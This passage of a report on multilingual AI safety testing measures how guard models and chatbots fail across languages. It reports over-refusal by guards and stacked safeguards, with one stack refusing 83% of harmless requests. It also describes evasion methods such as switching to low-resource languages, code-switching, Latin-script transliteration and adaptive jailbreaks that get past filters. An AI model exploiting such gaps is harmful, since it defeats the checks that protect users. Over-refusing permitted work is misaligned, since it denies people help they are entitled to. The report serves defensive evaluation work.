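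Two of the three leading commercial guards in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, were not tested in Swahili or Amharic, so the study shows their stability only in German, French and Turkish. Many of the open guards blocked 26% to 37% of safe steps in English under the study's shared prompt, and few operators would deploy a guard with that error rate. Translating requests into English before they reach the guard, or setting a separate threshold for each language, may help, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test any remedy.

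### Guards that judge text

In the agent benchmark, the dangerous part was the action, and its language never changed. A guard that judges text has a harder task, because the harmful passage itself appears in the new language. Researchers usually report these tests as F1 scores, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

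In the worked example, the guard's F1 is 85.7 in English and 76.9 in P, on a scale of 0 to 100. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the guard missed more harm or blocked more harmless requests. An overly strict guard can also get a high F1 when nearly all the test items are harmful. If 90 of 100 requests are harmful, a guard that flags everything scores 94.7.

Kumar and colleagues compared guards on English requests and on code-switched versions, using two collections, CSRT and Aegis. CSRT consists of mixed-language attacks on language models, and nearly all of its requests are harmful. Aegis is a more general safety set.

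| Guard | CSRT, English | CSRT, code-switched | Aegis, English | Aegis, code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| PolyGuard (larger Qwen version) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 85.1 |

On CSRT, Llama Guard 2 lost nearly 12 points, while Llama Guard 3 hardly changed. MD-Judge had the second-highest English score of the four guards but the lowest code-switched score, so an operator choosing between it and Llama Guard 3 on English results would have picked MD-Judge, which did far worse on mixed text. On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 lost about as little as on CSRT and the other three lost less than they had there, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the test set.

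GPT-4o supplied the labels for CSRT, and each guard ran only once, with no placebo, so small differences in the table may be noise. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024), supports that caution. It also used CSRT and found that Llama Guard 3 fell from 80.2 to 75.3. *MrGuard* reports a fall from 80.7 to 77.1, using its own code-switched versions of the same underlying requests. Across the three comparisons, Llama Guard 3's loss on code-switched text ranges from zero to about five points. For MD-Judge, Yang and colleagues found a collapse of the same size as Kumar and colleagues did.

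The 2024 benchmark also includes a real case where F1 is misleading. The guard Aegis-Defensive scored 73.1 on the non-English part of one collection and 67.6 on the English part. Every item in that collection was a safety problem. On a different set, the guard wrongly flagged many harmless requests in low-resource languages. Yang and colleagues suggest that its tendency to flag such languages explains the higher non-English score.

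More recently, Kabir and colleagues tested three guards on 1,351 unsafe Bangla requests, each written in Bangla script, in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, and in Latin letters. The table shows the share of requests that each guard missed.

| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
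| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Mixing languages lowered each guard's score by 2 to 3 points. Writing the same words in Latin letters nearly doubled PolyGuard's misses and more than doubled those of IndicGuard, a guard made for Indian languages. Many Bangla speakers type this way every day, so Bangla in Latin letters needs its own row in the coverage map.

Llama Guard 3's verdicts changed least, but only because it missed more than half of the unsafe requests in every form. A paired test measures the change between two versions of a request, so a guard that does equally badly on both will pass. The operator also has to check recall in each language.

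Software produced the mixed and Latin-letter versions, and nobody checked them by hand. Mechanically mixed text may lack the grammar of real code-switching, so the guards might do better or worse on what people actually write. About a quarter of the "unsafe" requests were insults that didn't ask for harmful help, and a guard whose policy permits insults would pass those by design. Including them affects the overall miss rate more than the difference between versions.

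*Going PLACES* (2026) used mixed-language requests that people wrote for image generators in a series of red-teaming challenges, in which participants try to provoke unsafe output. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English and compared how ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, judged the two versions. It flagged 2.13% of the requests in English but passed them in their original mixed form. ShieldGemma judged over 90% of the requests safe in either version. If it flagged fewer than 10% in English, then more than a fifth of those flags disappeared when the languages were mixed.

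### Failures that an average hides

The operator in the worked example now tests the same guard in four more invented languages, again with 200 harmful requests in each.

| Language | Harmful requests caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| P | 160 | 80% |
| Q | 182 | 91% |
| R | 180 | 90% |
| S | 178 | 89% |
| T | 110 | 55% |
| All five | 810 of 1,000 | 81% |

The guard passes if the operator requires an average recall of 80%, even though it misses 90 of 200 harmful requests in language T, compared with 20 in English. Weighting the average by traffic can hide this gap further. If only 1% of users write in T and the rest are spread evenly over the other four languages, the average rises to about 87%. People who write in T still have a filter that misses nearly half of harmful requests, and evaders can still switch to T.

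Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In LinguaGuardBench, TS-Guard's false-positive rate fell by 2.2 points in Swahili and rose by 1.8 in Amharic. The combined change for the low-resource languages was −0.2 points, which would make the guard appear to behave as it did in English.

The same thing happens within a single language. The 1,220 steps in LinguaGuardBench come from only 58 requests, and a few of those requests account for much of the change in verdicts. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish. For one request, to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris, the share of the 26 steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. That request accounts for nearly a fifth of all the verdicts TS-Guard changed in Turkish. In Swahili, the share of steps it blocked for another request fell from 92% to 33%.

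Long requests that listed several tasks were affected repeatedly, across guards and languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest testing such requests in a low-resource language as an easy first check. They also acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treated the 589 agent runs as independent even though many share a request. An operator with a fixed budget therefore learns more from testing 200 different requests than from testing 20 requests in ten versions each.

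An operator can guard against all of these by setting a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate that each language must meet separately, and by reading the flips one by one. A speaker of the language should read the flipped pairs first, because mistranslations are most likely there. Once those are removed, the remaining flips show which kinds of request the filter misses in that language, which a single recall figure can't show.

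## Testing what the model does with requests the guard lets through

When a filter misses a harmful request, the protected model may refuse it, misread it, write something nobody can follow, or give the help the user wanted. Only the last is a harmful answer. To measure how often it happens, an operator can turn off the filters in a test environment and send the model harmful requests in each language where the coverage map shows a gap. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything in a language would get a perfect score in that language.

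### Scoring the four outcomes

| Outcome | What a reviewer finds in the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, in whatever language | 0 |
| Misunderstanding | The model answers a different question, translates the request, or states that it can't read the language | 0 |
| Incoherent reply | A speaker of the language can't follow the text | 0 |
| Usable compliance | The reply gives real help with the harmful task | 1 |

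The model's bypass rate is the average score. The operator should also report the share of each outcome, because the three outcomes that score zero have different causes.

Many evaluations label replies only as harmful or not harmful. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, Cohere Labs Community's account of tests with mixed-language prompts, describes many replies that fitted neither label well. Some were in the wrong language, some treated the prompt as a translation exercise, and some made no sense.

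Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a model in each of two invented languages, P and T.

| | P | T |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 120 | 70 |
| Misunderstandings | 20 | 50 |
| Incoherent replies | 20 | 50 |
| Usable compliance | 40 | 30 |
| Bypass rate | 20% | 15% |
| Rate if every reply except a refusal counted as a success | 40% | 65% |
| Compliance as a share of refusals and compliance | 25% | 30% |

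Counting incoherent and mistaken replies as successes would make T's bypass rate seem to be 65%, although only 30 of the 200 replies would help anyone do harm. The operator might then spend money on T that would be better spent on P.

Those replies aren't evidence of good safety training either. When the model understood a request in T well enough to refuse or comply, it complied 30% of the time, compared with 25% in P. If a later version understood every request in T and complied at the same rate, the bypass rate would double to 30% with no change in safety training.

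Reviewers have to judge whether a reply is usable, which doesn't require good grammar. A clumsy answer with correct instructions still scores 1, because an evader may read it through a translation service.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* shows that a two-label score can hide models' trouble with a language. The researchers gave models harmful requests in English, along with web pages in English or in translation. Commercial models refused 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones. In another 9.0% of the answers with translated pages, the models cited difficulty with the language. A two-label score would count those answers as safe, like refusals.

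### Counting only requests that are safe in English

A model that gives a harmful answer in Swahili might have given the same answer in English, in which case the translation bypassed nothing. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, excludes such cases by counting only the requests that a model answered safely in English:

conditional bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in translation ÷ requests safe in English

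The study tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Mean conditional bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so even at the low end, translation led to unsafe answers for more than one in five requests that the models had answered safely in English.

The conditional rate is easy to misread, as three hypothetical models show. Each receives the same 100 harmful requests in English and in one other language.

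| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Safe in English | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in translation | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Unsafe in both | 8 | 40 | 11 |
| Overall unsafe rate in translation | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| Conditional bypass rate | 27/90 = 30% | 10/50 = 20% | 9/60 = 15% |

Model Y has a lower conditional rate than Model X, but it gives more harmful answers in both languages. It answers few requests safely in English, so few can become unsafe in translation. Model Z gives half as many harmful answers in translation as in English, yet its conditional rate is still 15%, because the formula counts the nine requests that became unsafe and ignores the 29 that became safe.

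Chance can also raise the conditional rate. If a model answers a request harmfully in four runs out of ten, whatever the language, then 40% of its safe English runs will be followed by an unsafe run in translation. A tester can measure this effect by running the English requests a second time and calculating how often an unsafe run follows a safe one. Only the excess over that rate is due to translation.

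### Why the models changed rank

Migone calculated the rates under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, even though the responses were the same.

Models X and Y show how this can happen. When each model is tested on the requests it answered safely in English, X's rate is 30% and Y's is 20%. Suppose Y answered 50 requests safely in English, X also answered all 50 safely, and 6 of X's answers became unsafe when the requests were translated. On these shared requests, X's rate is 12% and Y's is still 20%, so X now has the lower rate.

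The other 40 requests in X's own set are ones that Y had already failed in English. They were probably harder, and X failed 21 of them after translation. Giving each model its own set therefore penalises the model that is safer in English. A shared set avoids this, but it leaves out the hard requests and shrinks with every model added to the comparison.

An operator choosing between two models should choose the set of requests before testing and publish each model's plain unsafe rate next to its conditional one. If the models' ranking depends on how the requests are chosen, the conditional rate is a poor reason to prefer either model.

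### What broken translations do to the result

Migone found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, broadly the same ones across models. However, this pattern overlapped with translation degeneracy, meaning translations breaking down, for instance into repeated fragments. High bypass rates in a language could therefore come from weak safety training or from broken requests. A model may not recognise the harmful purpose of a garbled request, and an automated grader may mislabel the confused reply.

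The differences between models are better supported. Migone reports that the pattern varied significantly between models and that this variation remained under every control in the study. If all the models received the same text, bad translations alone can't easily explain the variation.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company account from the previous year, appears to describe the same study. It reports that commercial software translated the prompts, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader labelled more than 210,000 outputs. That is about 266 outputs for each model in each language. Migone is Welo Data's vice president of research and innovation, according to a later company statement (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

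Welo Data (2025) reported that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Africa's Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 25%, the African rate would be about 35% to 39%. The company attributed the difference to how much data models have in each family. The 2026 paper's caveat about broken translations makes that explanation less certain, because translation software also depends on data. Welo Data announced the results in November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

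### Separating the model, the request and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why an answer was unsafe. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here, the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct.

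The test used 315 requests in ten languages from MultiJail, an existing test set. It covered 16 commercial models from five families, most of them run at four settings for how random the wording is, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million responses.

In simplified form, the method estimates:

probability of a safe answer = σ(θ − β − γ − τ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

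The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Parameter | Meaning | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The model's general safety | A weak model from a hard set of requests |
| β (beta) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | A hard request from a hard language |
| γ (gamma) | How much the language adds to the difficulty of every request | A general language effect from trouble with a few requests |
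| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of one request in one language | A mistranslation or a local meaning from a general weakness |

For a model with a θ of 2 and a request with a β of 0.5, the probability of a safe answer in English, where γ and τ are zero, is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language with a γ of 0.3, it falls to 77%. If the request also has a τ of 1 in that language, it falls to 55%. A τ that large would give the operator reason to check the request's translation before blaming the model's general ability in the language.

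The full formula also has a term for how much each model's safety changes in each language, and another for how sharply a request separates safe models from unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues needed the language term because switching languages made some models less safe and others safer, by different amounts. GPT models often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali.

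Grok could have appeared safer in low-resource languages because it misunderstood the requests, so the researchers used another model to check its replies for misunderstandings. That model found them in 2.2% of cases. After the researchers corrected for these, Grok's replies in English were still six to nine percentage points less safe than those in each of the low-resource languages.

The reversal appeared again in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, on a second test set, XSafety. These included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than in the first set, so whether a configuration shows the reversal depends partly on the requests. Several configurations are the same model at different settings, so the 22 configurations represent far fewer than 22 models. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for what causes the reversal.

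### Are rarer languages always less safe?

There is good evidence that models tend to produce harmful content more often in low-resource languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found this about three times as likely as in high-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test in which Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. When the same requests were made in five other languages, 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. That is far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 in 2023, but the two tests used different models, requests and ways of counting.

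In the item-response study, too, the two lowest-resource languages had the largest share of requests that were harder than in English after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable in these languages, for which operators also have the least other evidence.

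This tendency has exceptions, including the 22 reversed configurations and some of the results for open models from Neuwinger and colleagues. One model gave harmful answers to 7.8% of requests in Amharic and 13.9% in Arabic, which has much more text online. Another gave harmful answers to 9.6% in Amharic and 3.4% in Arabic. An operator who assumed the rarer language was riskier would therefore be wrong about the first model.

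A low rate in a rare language may only mean that the model is weak in that language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of Indian languages, raises the same possibility. The incomprehension check makes this explanation unlikely for Grok, but an operator can't assume the same for a smaller model.

Migone's results and those of Zhang and colleagues could both be right, even about the same model. Model Z in the worked example is safer in translation, and a comparison of overall rates would show this. The conditional rate can't show it, because it leaves out every request that got an unsafe response in English and so records only the safety a model loses in translation.

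The samples also differ. All of Migone's languages except English are low-resource, while the item-response study includes widely used languages such as Chinese, Italian and Korean. Machine translation probably added more errors to Migone's requests than to MultiJail, whose makers describe it as natively translated. The figures of 21.9% to 44.4% therefore can't be compared directly with the item-response study's overall unsafe rates of 2.3% to 28.1%.

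The conditional rate applies to an evader who switches languages after a refusal in English. For someone who writes only in Bengali, the plain unsafe rate in Bengali is more relevant, regardless of how the model would have responded in English. An operator concerned about both kinds of user needs both rates.

### Checking the translations

Translation errors can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. Zhang and colleagues had speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali read 945 requests that were supposed to be natively translated. The readers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% had some defect.

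Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the whole set, but it mattered much more among the extreme cases. The 50 cases with the highest τ included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. One turned a request about starting a car without its key into a request about warming the car up. A model that answers the mistranslated request has done nothing wrong, but a grader working from the English original may mark the answer unsafe.

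An automated check rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless even in English, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. The test marks a model down for helping with these requests, even though helping is the correct response.

Poor translations can also hide a model's weakness. When Marx and Dunaiski replaced machine translation with human translators, the rate of harmful responses rose by 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, two South African languages. The machine-translated requests were worse, which had made the models' safety training look better than it was.

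As with a guard's flipped verdicts, speakers of each language should first check the requests whose result in that language differs sharply from the result in others. Zhang and colleagues found serious mistakes among such requests. Speakers should then check a random sample in each language to estimate the overall error rate.

### Checking the grader

Large tests depend on a language model to label the answers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and two people checked its labels on 300 answers. They agreed with it on whether an answer was safe in 93.2% to 96.6% of cases. Speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali assessed the answers in those languages, but the reviewers relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages, including Swahili and Javanese.

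Even a good grader can distort a low rate of harmful answers. If 3% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 4% of the safe answers, the measured rate will be 6.9%, more than twice the true one. If the grader wrongly flags more safe answers in one language than in another, the operator will see a safety gap that doesn't exist.

Translating answers into English before grading them can change their labels. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested this on 163 answers to requests in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. The label stayed the same for 72.4% of the answers, changed from safe to harmful for 31, and changed from harmful to safe for 14. This raised the share labeled harmful from 46.6% to 57.1%. The comparison doesn't show which labels were right, because the translation may have either exposed harm that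 the grader had missed in Igbo or introduced it.

Graders also have particular trouble when harm depends on context. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study of 28 languages in which models used as graders struggled with subtle content such as microaggressions and bias. In the small Llama test, the highest rate was 24% in Yoruba, another Nigerian language, for requests that came with background text. That figure comes from six answers out of 25, all labelled by a machine, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. The English rate of zero on the same 25 requests is also imprecise, because the study's margin of error runs up to 13.3%.

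Speakers of the language being tested should read every answer that the grader labels as usable compliance, along with a random sample of the others. Reading only the flagged answers would remove false alarms but would not reveal harm the grader missed. The speakers need to see the English original, the translated request and the untranslated reply, because errors may have entered at any of these points.

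### Tests written by speakers

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the dangers its English-speaking writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues concluded that translated benchmarks represent culturally rooted harms poorly. Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem when speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with an unusually high τ. Twelve referred to something foreign to the culture or had lost their threatening tone.

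Large-scale tests still usually rely on translated prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from several other countries. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages.

Some newer tests instead use requests written by speakers of the languages being tested. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes UbuntuGuard, for which 155 subject experts in six African countries wrote the requests. According to Olofsson, UbuntuGuard's results show that benchmarks built around English overestimate safety in other languages.

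A larger set, the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, came out on 29 July 2026. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that it grew out of a public challenge run by Zindi, a data-science platform, and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Participants made more than 42,000 attempts to get a model to misbehave, and the organisers kept 4,216 validated tests from 307 people. Of these tests, 33.4% are in Swahili, 21.6% in Hausa and 14.1% in Yoruba, with Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan making up most of the rest. Unsafe medical advice, which affects ordinary users as well as people trying to evade safeguards, is the subject of 7.7% of the tests.

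The published material includes no results for any model, so an operator can't yet use the benchmark to find out which model is safer in Hausa. The operator has to run the tests and find Hausa speakers to grade the answers.

A test written in Hausa also has no English version, so its conditional bypass rate can't be calculated. Many of the African tests combine the language with a technique such as role-play or an indirect request, so a harmful answer may have little to do with the language. Translating the test into English and running both versions would help separate the two causes, but the translation could lose the local meaning that made the test useful. Reporting results from speaker-written tests and translated requests separately is better than averaging them.

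The number of tests also limits what an operator can learn in the smaller languages. Akan has 3.2% of the total, or about 135 tests. With that many tests, a measured bypass rate of 20% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so an operator could detect a serious weakness but not a modest improvement after a model update.

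## Working out and testing the bypass rate of the whole stack

Testing each layer separately gives several failure rates, which the operator has to combine into one bypass rate for the stack. A request has to get past three layers in turn, so this rate is the product of three probabilities:

bypass rate of the stack = P(input filter passes the request) × P(model complies, given that the filter passed the request) × P(output filter passes the answer, given that the model complied)

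The bypass rate of the whole stack follows from the chain rule of probability. If an input filter passes 20% of harmful requests in some language, the model gives usable help with 30% of those, and the output filter passes half of the resulting answers, the bypass rate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%.

The rule is exact if each probability describes the requests that reach that layer. Operators seldom have such figures. They usually have a miss rate for the guard from one test set and a compliance rate for the model from another, each averaged over all harmful requests. Multiplying those averages is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make the next layer more likely to fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition for the product formula and says that everyone recommends layers while "nobody says what a layer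 is worth".

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is an appealing shortcut because it can give a very low bypass rate for the whole stack. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If ten of these failed independently, they would all fail together once in ten billion attempts.

### Why multiplying averages gives the wrong answer

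Suppose 90% of harmful attempts are in English, which every layer covers, and 10% are in a language that neither filter covers. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each language.

| Failure rate | English | Uncovered language | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter passes the request | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Model complies | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Output filter passes the answer | 10% | 50% | 14% |
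| Product of the three | 0.025% | 12% | 0.125% |

An operator who multiplied the averages would report a bypass rate of 0.125%, or one attempt in 800. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.025% + 0.1 × 12%, or 1.22%, nearly ten times as high. Someone who always uses the uncovered language gets a harmful answer on 12% of attempts, 96 times the reported rate.

The error becomes clear if we follow a million attempts through the stack.

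| Attempts remaining | English | Uncovered language | Share in the uncovered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| After the input filter | 45,000 | 60,000 | 57% |
| After the model | 2,250 | 24,000 | 91% |
| After the output filter | 225 | 12,000 | 98% |

Each layer stops most of the English attempts but a much smaller share of the others, so the mix of languages changes from layer to layer. The model complies with 25% of the requests that reach it, compared with an average of 8.5% over the original mix. Of the harmful answers that reach the output filter, 91% are in the language where it misses half, so it passes 46.6% of them overall, compared with an average of 14% over the original mix. With the first layer's pass rate of 10.5%, the chain rule gives the correct bypass rate of 10.5% × 25% × 46.6% = 1.22%.

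For two layers, a single number can describe how far the failures go together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the identity

P(both layers fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. When ρ is 0, only the product remains. In the example, p₁ is 0.105 and p₂ is 0.085, so independent layers would both fail on 0.89% of attempts. In fact, 26,250 of the million attempts get past both, or 2.63%. Solving for ρ gives about 0.20. Language alone created that correlation, because the failures were independent within each language.

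A correlation of 0.20 nearly triples the rate at which both layers fail here. When failure rates are low, their product is tiny and the correlation term easily outweighs it. If two layers each fail on 10% of attempts, both would fail on 1% of attempts if they were independent, and a ρ of 0.20 would add 1.8 points.

The largest possible ρ also depends on the failure rates. It can reach 1 only if the two layers fail at the same rate, and in the example it can't exceed 0.89. Comparing raw correlations between pairs of layers with different failure rates can therefore be misleading.

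### When layers share a weakness

Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem, which they call common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, considers two barriers that a single event can defeat together. If that event has probability q, and the barriers otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both fail with probability q + (1 − q)q₁q₂. Two independent barriers that each fail 5% of the time would both fail 0.25% of the time. Adding a common cause with a probability of 1% raises this to about 1.25%, so the common cause accounts for four-fifths of the cases in which both fail.

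An uncovered language has much the same effect, except that the filters usually still catch something. Filters are also likely to weaken in the same languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that every guard whose verdicts changed with the language did at least as badly in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

The worked example optimistically assumes that the layers are independent within a language. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested that assumption for five guards that judge an agent's actions, but did not vary the language. The test used 560 actions labelled as ones to block. Four guards were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text.

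| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Expected to be missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The identity gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges. Yang converted this overlap into the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. Any two judges equalled only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers under the stricter way of counting misses, while the rules plus one judge equalled 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies recovered little of the shortfall from two full layers.

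Yang also found that the judges' failures were still associated within the three collections of actions, so the correlation did not come merely from pooling collections of differing difficulty, the way it came from pooling two languages in the worked example. An operator who splits the results by language should therefore expect some correlation to remain. If the first two layers had a ρ of 0.4 in the uncovered language, both would fail on 33.6% of requests instead of 24%, and the stack's bypass rate would rise from 12% to 16.8%.

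A layer that works by a different method seems to add more than another model of the same kind. Rules that match the text of a command might also be less sensitive to the language of the user's request, though Yang's experiment can't show that. The evidence has other limits. Only a handful of actions were missed by both the rules and a judge, so Yang reports detecting no correlation but doesn't claim that their misses are independent. The rules also missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection they hadn't been written for, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the guards.

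### What changes when an adversary attacks the assembled stack

An adversary who adapts to each safeguard makes "failing together" harder to define. In an August 2026 study that also didn't vary language, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that earlier work tended to conflate.

| Quantity | What the tester holds fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The harmful task; the adversary adapts the wording to each safeguard | Can an adversary obtain the same harmful tasks past each safeguard? |
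| Same input | The exact text | Do two safeguards fail on the same text? |
| Assembled stack | Nothing; the adversary attacks the deployed system | How often does the adversary succeed in practice? |

The two-layer identity applies only to the second measure. Suppose one filter misses a request in invented language P and another misses the same request in language Q. By the first measure, both filters are vulnerable to that task. But if each filter catches the version the other misses, neither text gets past both. Listing the languages in which each filter has failed therefore can't replace running the same texts through every layer.

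Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two open models and tested them with 100 harmful requests, running each request three times. One safeguard judged both requests and answers. Most of the others inspected the text of the prompt, read the model's internal activity or changed how the model received the prompt. The main target was Vicuna-7B and the second was Llama-2-7B, both released in 2023 and far weaker than current models. They chose a weakly protected model because the correlation between failures is undefined if a layer never fails.

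The guard cut the first automated adversary's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3% (95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%). It made little difference against a second adversary with a thirtieth of the search budget, which succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% with the guard (95% interval 15.0% to 23.8%). The two intervals don't overlap. An operator who had tested the guard only against the first adversary would have overestimated its protection against the second.

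Because the guard provided most of the stack's protection in the first test, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards together without it. The adversary succeeded in 57% of attempts. They had predicted 47% by counting the requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone. This method already allows for safeguards tending to fail on the same requests. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given only about 14%, partly because each rate already included the model's own refusals, so the product counted them six times. The strongest of the six safeguards alone allowed 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven points.

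Pairs of safeguards did worse, and none of the four pairs tested lowered the adversary's success rate below its rate against the stronger safeguard alone. The bypass rate also exceeded the prediction on Llama-2, where it was 6.3% for six safeguards instead of the predicted 1.3%.

The study also shows why testers shouldn't read too much into correlation. When the first adversary attacked Vicuna twice with no safeguards, its successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62 because some requests were easier than others. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation than that. On identical texts, two of the safeguards had a perfect correlation because neither had blocked anything. A tester who included a run with no safeguards would notice this immediately.

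Adding layers also increased refusals of harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one safeguard, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Some safeguards changed what the later ones received, and out of 100 harmless requests, the stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Filters that only pass or block text should interact less, but the false positive rate still has to be measured on the full stack.

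### Evidence that varies the language

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested two simple defences in ten languages on six models. One was a prompt that made the model check its own answer for harm. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 200 plainly worded harmful requests before and after adding that prompt, for three of the models. The "after" figures are calculated from the percentage improvements reported in the paper.

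| Model | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0.0% | 5.5% → 0.5% | 4.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 33.0% → 17.0% | 49.5% → 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 3.0% | 47.5% → 36.0% |

Llama's rate in Telugu, a major language of southern India, fell by 15 percentage points, about twice the fall in English, but was still more than five times the English rate afterwards. Across all the models and languages, the rate before the defence strongly predicted the rate after it, with a correlation of 0.88. Less safe languages tended to improve more in percentage points but remained less safe.

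Qwen's results show why a defence needs testing in every language, including English. The same prompt more than doubled Qwen's unsafe answers in English but reduced them in Swahili. Atil and colleagues suggest that the smaller model follows such instructions less well. The Swahili figure calls for caution because their rates exclude answers labelled invalid, and no Swahili speaker had yet checked the labels.

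The other defence was a small classifier that read the model's answers, as an output filter does. The researchers trained it on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, and the best versions had an F1 of 0.89 on further answers from that model. On the other five models' answers to the same kind of request, the best F1 was 0.68, because recall stayed high at 0.89 but only 55% of the flags were correct. An output filter's test results may therefore stop applying when the operator replaces the protected model, even if the languages stay the same. Atil and colleagues tested the two defences separately, so their figures can't show how often both would fail.

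The second study follows attacks from a filter through to the model's behaviour. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads for a user. A classifier checks the text first. If it flags the text, the system adds a security notice to the model's instructions but still lets the model read the text. In May 2026 they reported results for seven models in English and Bangla.

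| Share of attacks that succeeded | English, no defence | English, with defence | Bangla, no defence | Bangla, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 31.1% | 21.2% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
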